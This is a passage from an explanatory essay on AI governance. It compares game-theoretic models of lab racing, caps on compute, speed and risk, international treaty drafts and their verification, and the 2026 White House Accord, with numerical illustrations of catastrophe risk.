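| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
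| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the danger of real AI. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly half their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't confirm that labs race this hard. With a starting risk of 25%, a common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but the contest accounts for less of the difference between racing and coordination. Its share, averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, falls from 65% to 44%.

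The last row matters most for policy because a government that fears a foreign rival may accept at most a year of delay, which would eliminate most of the benefit.

Gan also tests rules that require more safety work without limiting capability research. If every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, all they have left. Risk falls to 53.6%. By the paper's formulas, it would have fallen to about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. With the same safety share and a common rule on capability research, the risk is 4.1%.

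Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. At 1.25 times the original productivity, risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their pace. Instead they raise capability research to 61% of compute, and risk falls only to 66%. The same risk compensation appeared earlier in the illustration, but here it cancels only about a quarter of the gain. The model probably exaggerates the response to the 25% rule, because its labs lose no revenue when they stop serving customers.

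If only one lab slows down, risk falls much less than under a rule covering all three. When a single lab cuts capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and risk falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the reduction the rule would bring. The other two labs still compete with each other and build dangerous systems, and they can more easily beat the slower lab to the prize. If all three promised to slow down voluntarily, each would gain by breaking the promise.

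Gan finds that labs could do without a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain from racing. This case is idealised, because real labs publish late and keep some findings private. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Capping performance, compute, speed or risk

A cap on performance limits what a system can do but not how risky it is. A compute cap does the same, but less precisely. A speed cap, such as Gan's common research share or a lower maximum speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model, determines when developers reach each level of performance but doesn't stop them from eventually reaching it. A cap on risk allows any level of performance that developers can make safe enough.

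The illustration shows how performance and risk caps differ when nobody knows in advance how dangerous the technology is. Suppose regulators expect a to be 0.01 and choose between capping performance at 25 and capping risk at 25%. If a is 0.01, the two rules have the same effect. Social value is again calculated with D = 1.

| Actual danger a | Risk under the performance cap | Social value | Performance under the risk cap | Social value |
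|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.5% | 18.8 | 50 | 25 |

The risk cap does better both when the technology is more dangerous than expected and when it is safer than expected. It also suits unequal developers. A risk cap of 30% would stop the leader in the earlier example at a performance of 30 and the laggard at 15, so the more dangerous developer would not win more often just because the leader had to stop.

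A risk cap requires someone who can measure risk. If a is 0.02 but the assessors believe it is 0.01, they will approve systems of performance 25 that carry a 50% risk. The risk cap is then no better than the performance cap. Developers would also have a strong reason to make their systems look safer than they are.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a cap on the monthly chance of catastrophe. A lab that reaches the cap slows down just enough to stay within it and moves the freed compute to safety research. Gan also sets a deadline for each level of capability, 12 months after the lab would reach it at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival take the lead.

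Whether a regulator can promise to meet both a cap on hazard and a deadline depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In the example, the cap is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If all compute goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the research would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for a full-speed takeoff and 12 for delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both the cap and the deadline.

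That calculation leaves no compute for building the final system, so the actual requirement is higher. One policy that would work is for the lab to put all its compute into safety research for a year and then follow the original development path. Compute quadruples during that year, so the lab can follow the path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. The policy satisfies both conditions if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers receive no service for 30 months.

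Fixed rules about compute shares, by contrast, make the delay predictable, but the risk depends on how well safety research goes.

### Treaty drafts, pacing plans and the White House Accord

Treaty drafts with compute caps go back to at least 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much more specific. The United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing AI chips, tracks new ones and checks their use. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

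The draft's cap on training compute is deliberately low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, took about four times as much as the cap would allow. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at that scale. The halt might last decades.

The calls made in 2026 to "pace" AI development are milder. Gan summarises four options from the AI Futures Project:

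- a temporary pause on improving the most capable systems, with all compute serving customers
- minimum shares of compute for customers (70%, for example) and published safety research (25%), which would leave at most 5% for capability research
- a delay of, say, nine months before a company may use its newest models for AI research
- a limit on each company's risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside assessors enforcing it

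Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also argued for pacing. According to Gan's summary, he thinks slower capability gains could give safety research and testing another year or two. In the three-lab model, that time would be useful but much less than the 51 extra months under the common rule.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these texts that the leading American companies have signed. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company commits to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*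 quotes the accord at length, including the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The US AI accord sets no penalties and no limit on performance, compute, speed or risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method.

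In Gan's three-lab model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. It can reduce risk only by increasing safety work, so the best case resembles the rule that raised the safety share to 25%. The model doesn't cover how well audits catch problems, though a good auditor could stop an individual bad release. Auditors could also become the assessors that a risk cap needs, but under the accord they check whether a company's controls work as intended, which is much easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

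Companies could not easily turn the accord into a speed limit by themselves. Gan notes that even regular meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement among competitors to delay their products would probably raise more. A government would have to permit such an agreement or impose the limit itself.

### Evasion and secret advances

Developers may evade a rule, and they gain most from doing so when everyone else complies. Scher and colleagues respond that large training runs need so many chips that intelligence agencies could find them through supply chains, electricity use and inspections. This argument is persuasive for training at today's scale, but less so after several years of better algorithms, when a dangerous run might need far fewer chips. That possibility is another reason for their restrictions on research.

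Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. At the start of the pause, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries continue to install chips during the pause, so a secret project that begins later can go faster. One that began two years into the pause would need less than six months.

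As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to monitor the other more closely, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to it. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible. Safety research that both sides can verify would extend the original limit to 25.5 months. The exact figures depend on assumed costs and national interests, but the mechanism seems sound. It is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's longer-term Plan A, in which the United States and China pause at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040.

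An agreement could give both sides more time to respond by limiting production of new chips as well as their use. Scher and colleagues propose tracking production, which would at least let both sides see how quickly that time was shrinking.

### Rivals outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues accept that a partial halt would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose offering other states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and sanctioning those that refuse.

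Gan's two-country model gives a slightly more encouraging result for a country that stops alone. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so a six-month lead lasts 12 months. But while the follower races, some domestic rules can raise the total chance of a catastrophe even though they lower the leader's own chance of causing one. In Gan's calibration, this happens with a monthly risk cap and with a delay on using new models for research. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when the systems are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly and avoid this problem.

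A country may sometimes be right to act alone, since limiting one of two developers in the illustration lowered the risk from 60% to 47%. But a rule that works well for companies in one country can be wrong when the strongest rival is in another.

### Lost benefits and racing up to the cap

A cap also delays useful systems. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits among the drawbacks of their treaty, along with losses to industry, the end of the American lead and the risk that secrets leak through inspections. They think the danger of extinction outweighs all of these. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely, or who expects AI to cure major diseases soon, could reasonably prefer a higher cap.

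Slower development can give customers more AI to use in the meantime. In the three-lab model, the common rule moves nearly all of the compute used for capability research to customers, whose share rises from 45% to about 95%. They use weaker models but can use them much more. Gan doesn't calculate whether they would be better off. His common rule maximizes the labs' joint payoff, which doesn't include customers' gains or outsiders' losses.

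Developers may also race up to a cap that is above current performance, unless there is a limit on speed as well. The treaty by Scher and colleagues largely avoids this, because the leading companies passed its compute cap long ago. But a cap announced years in advance could encourage companies to train their largest models before it takes effect.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

Many people who favour racing see the contest between states as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this view with an example. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a treaty has to work against both states' incentive to race.

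Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing raises the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of war, since a state that expects its rival to gain complete dominance may attack first. They also doubt that the first state with AGI could dominate the others. If they are right, racing is more dangerous and has less to gain than the example assumes, and it makes sense only for a state that is certain its rival will race.

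In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when self-interest favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In their model, each of two states either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs C. σ measures how uncertain the technology is, and racing is less likely to decide the outcome when σ is higher.

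Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally capable states.

| W | σ | Both can agree to pause if C is above | Each pauses even if the other races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Both states race below the lower threshold, and both pause above the higher one, even without an agreement. Between the thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Inspections are most useful here because they can give each state a reason to expect the other to pause.

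Getting both states to pause is harder when their capabilities are unequal. If W is 1, σ is 0.1 and one state leads by 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing, even if the leader pauses, until C exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses.

The model makes a moratorium look easier than it is. In the model, if two equal states both pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely, so the pause is worth half a safe win to each. A real moratorium would postpone that prize, perhaps for decades. If states valued the pause at a quarter of a safe win, with everything else unchanged, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction would put C far above either number, but a government that expects a recoverable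 accident might not.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the potential harm from AI as great. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. These show growing concern, but expressing concern is easier than giving up a lead. When the US government and the leading companies signed an accord in September 2026, they let each company decide how fast to develop AI.
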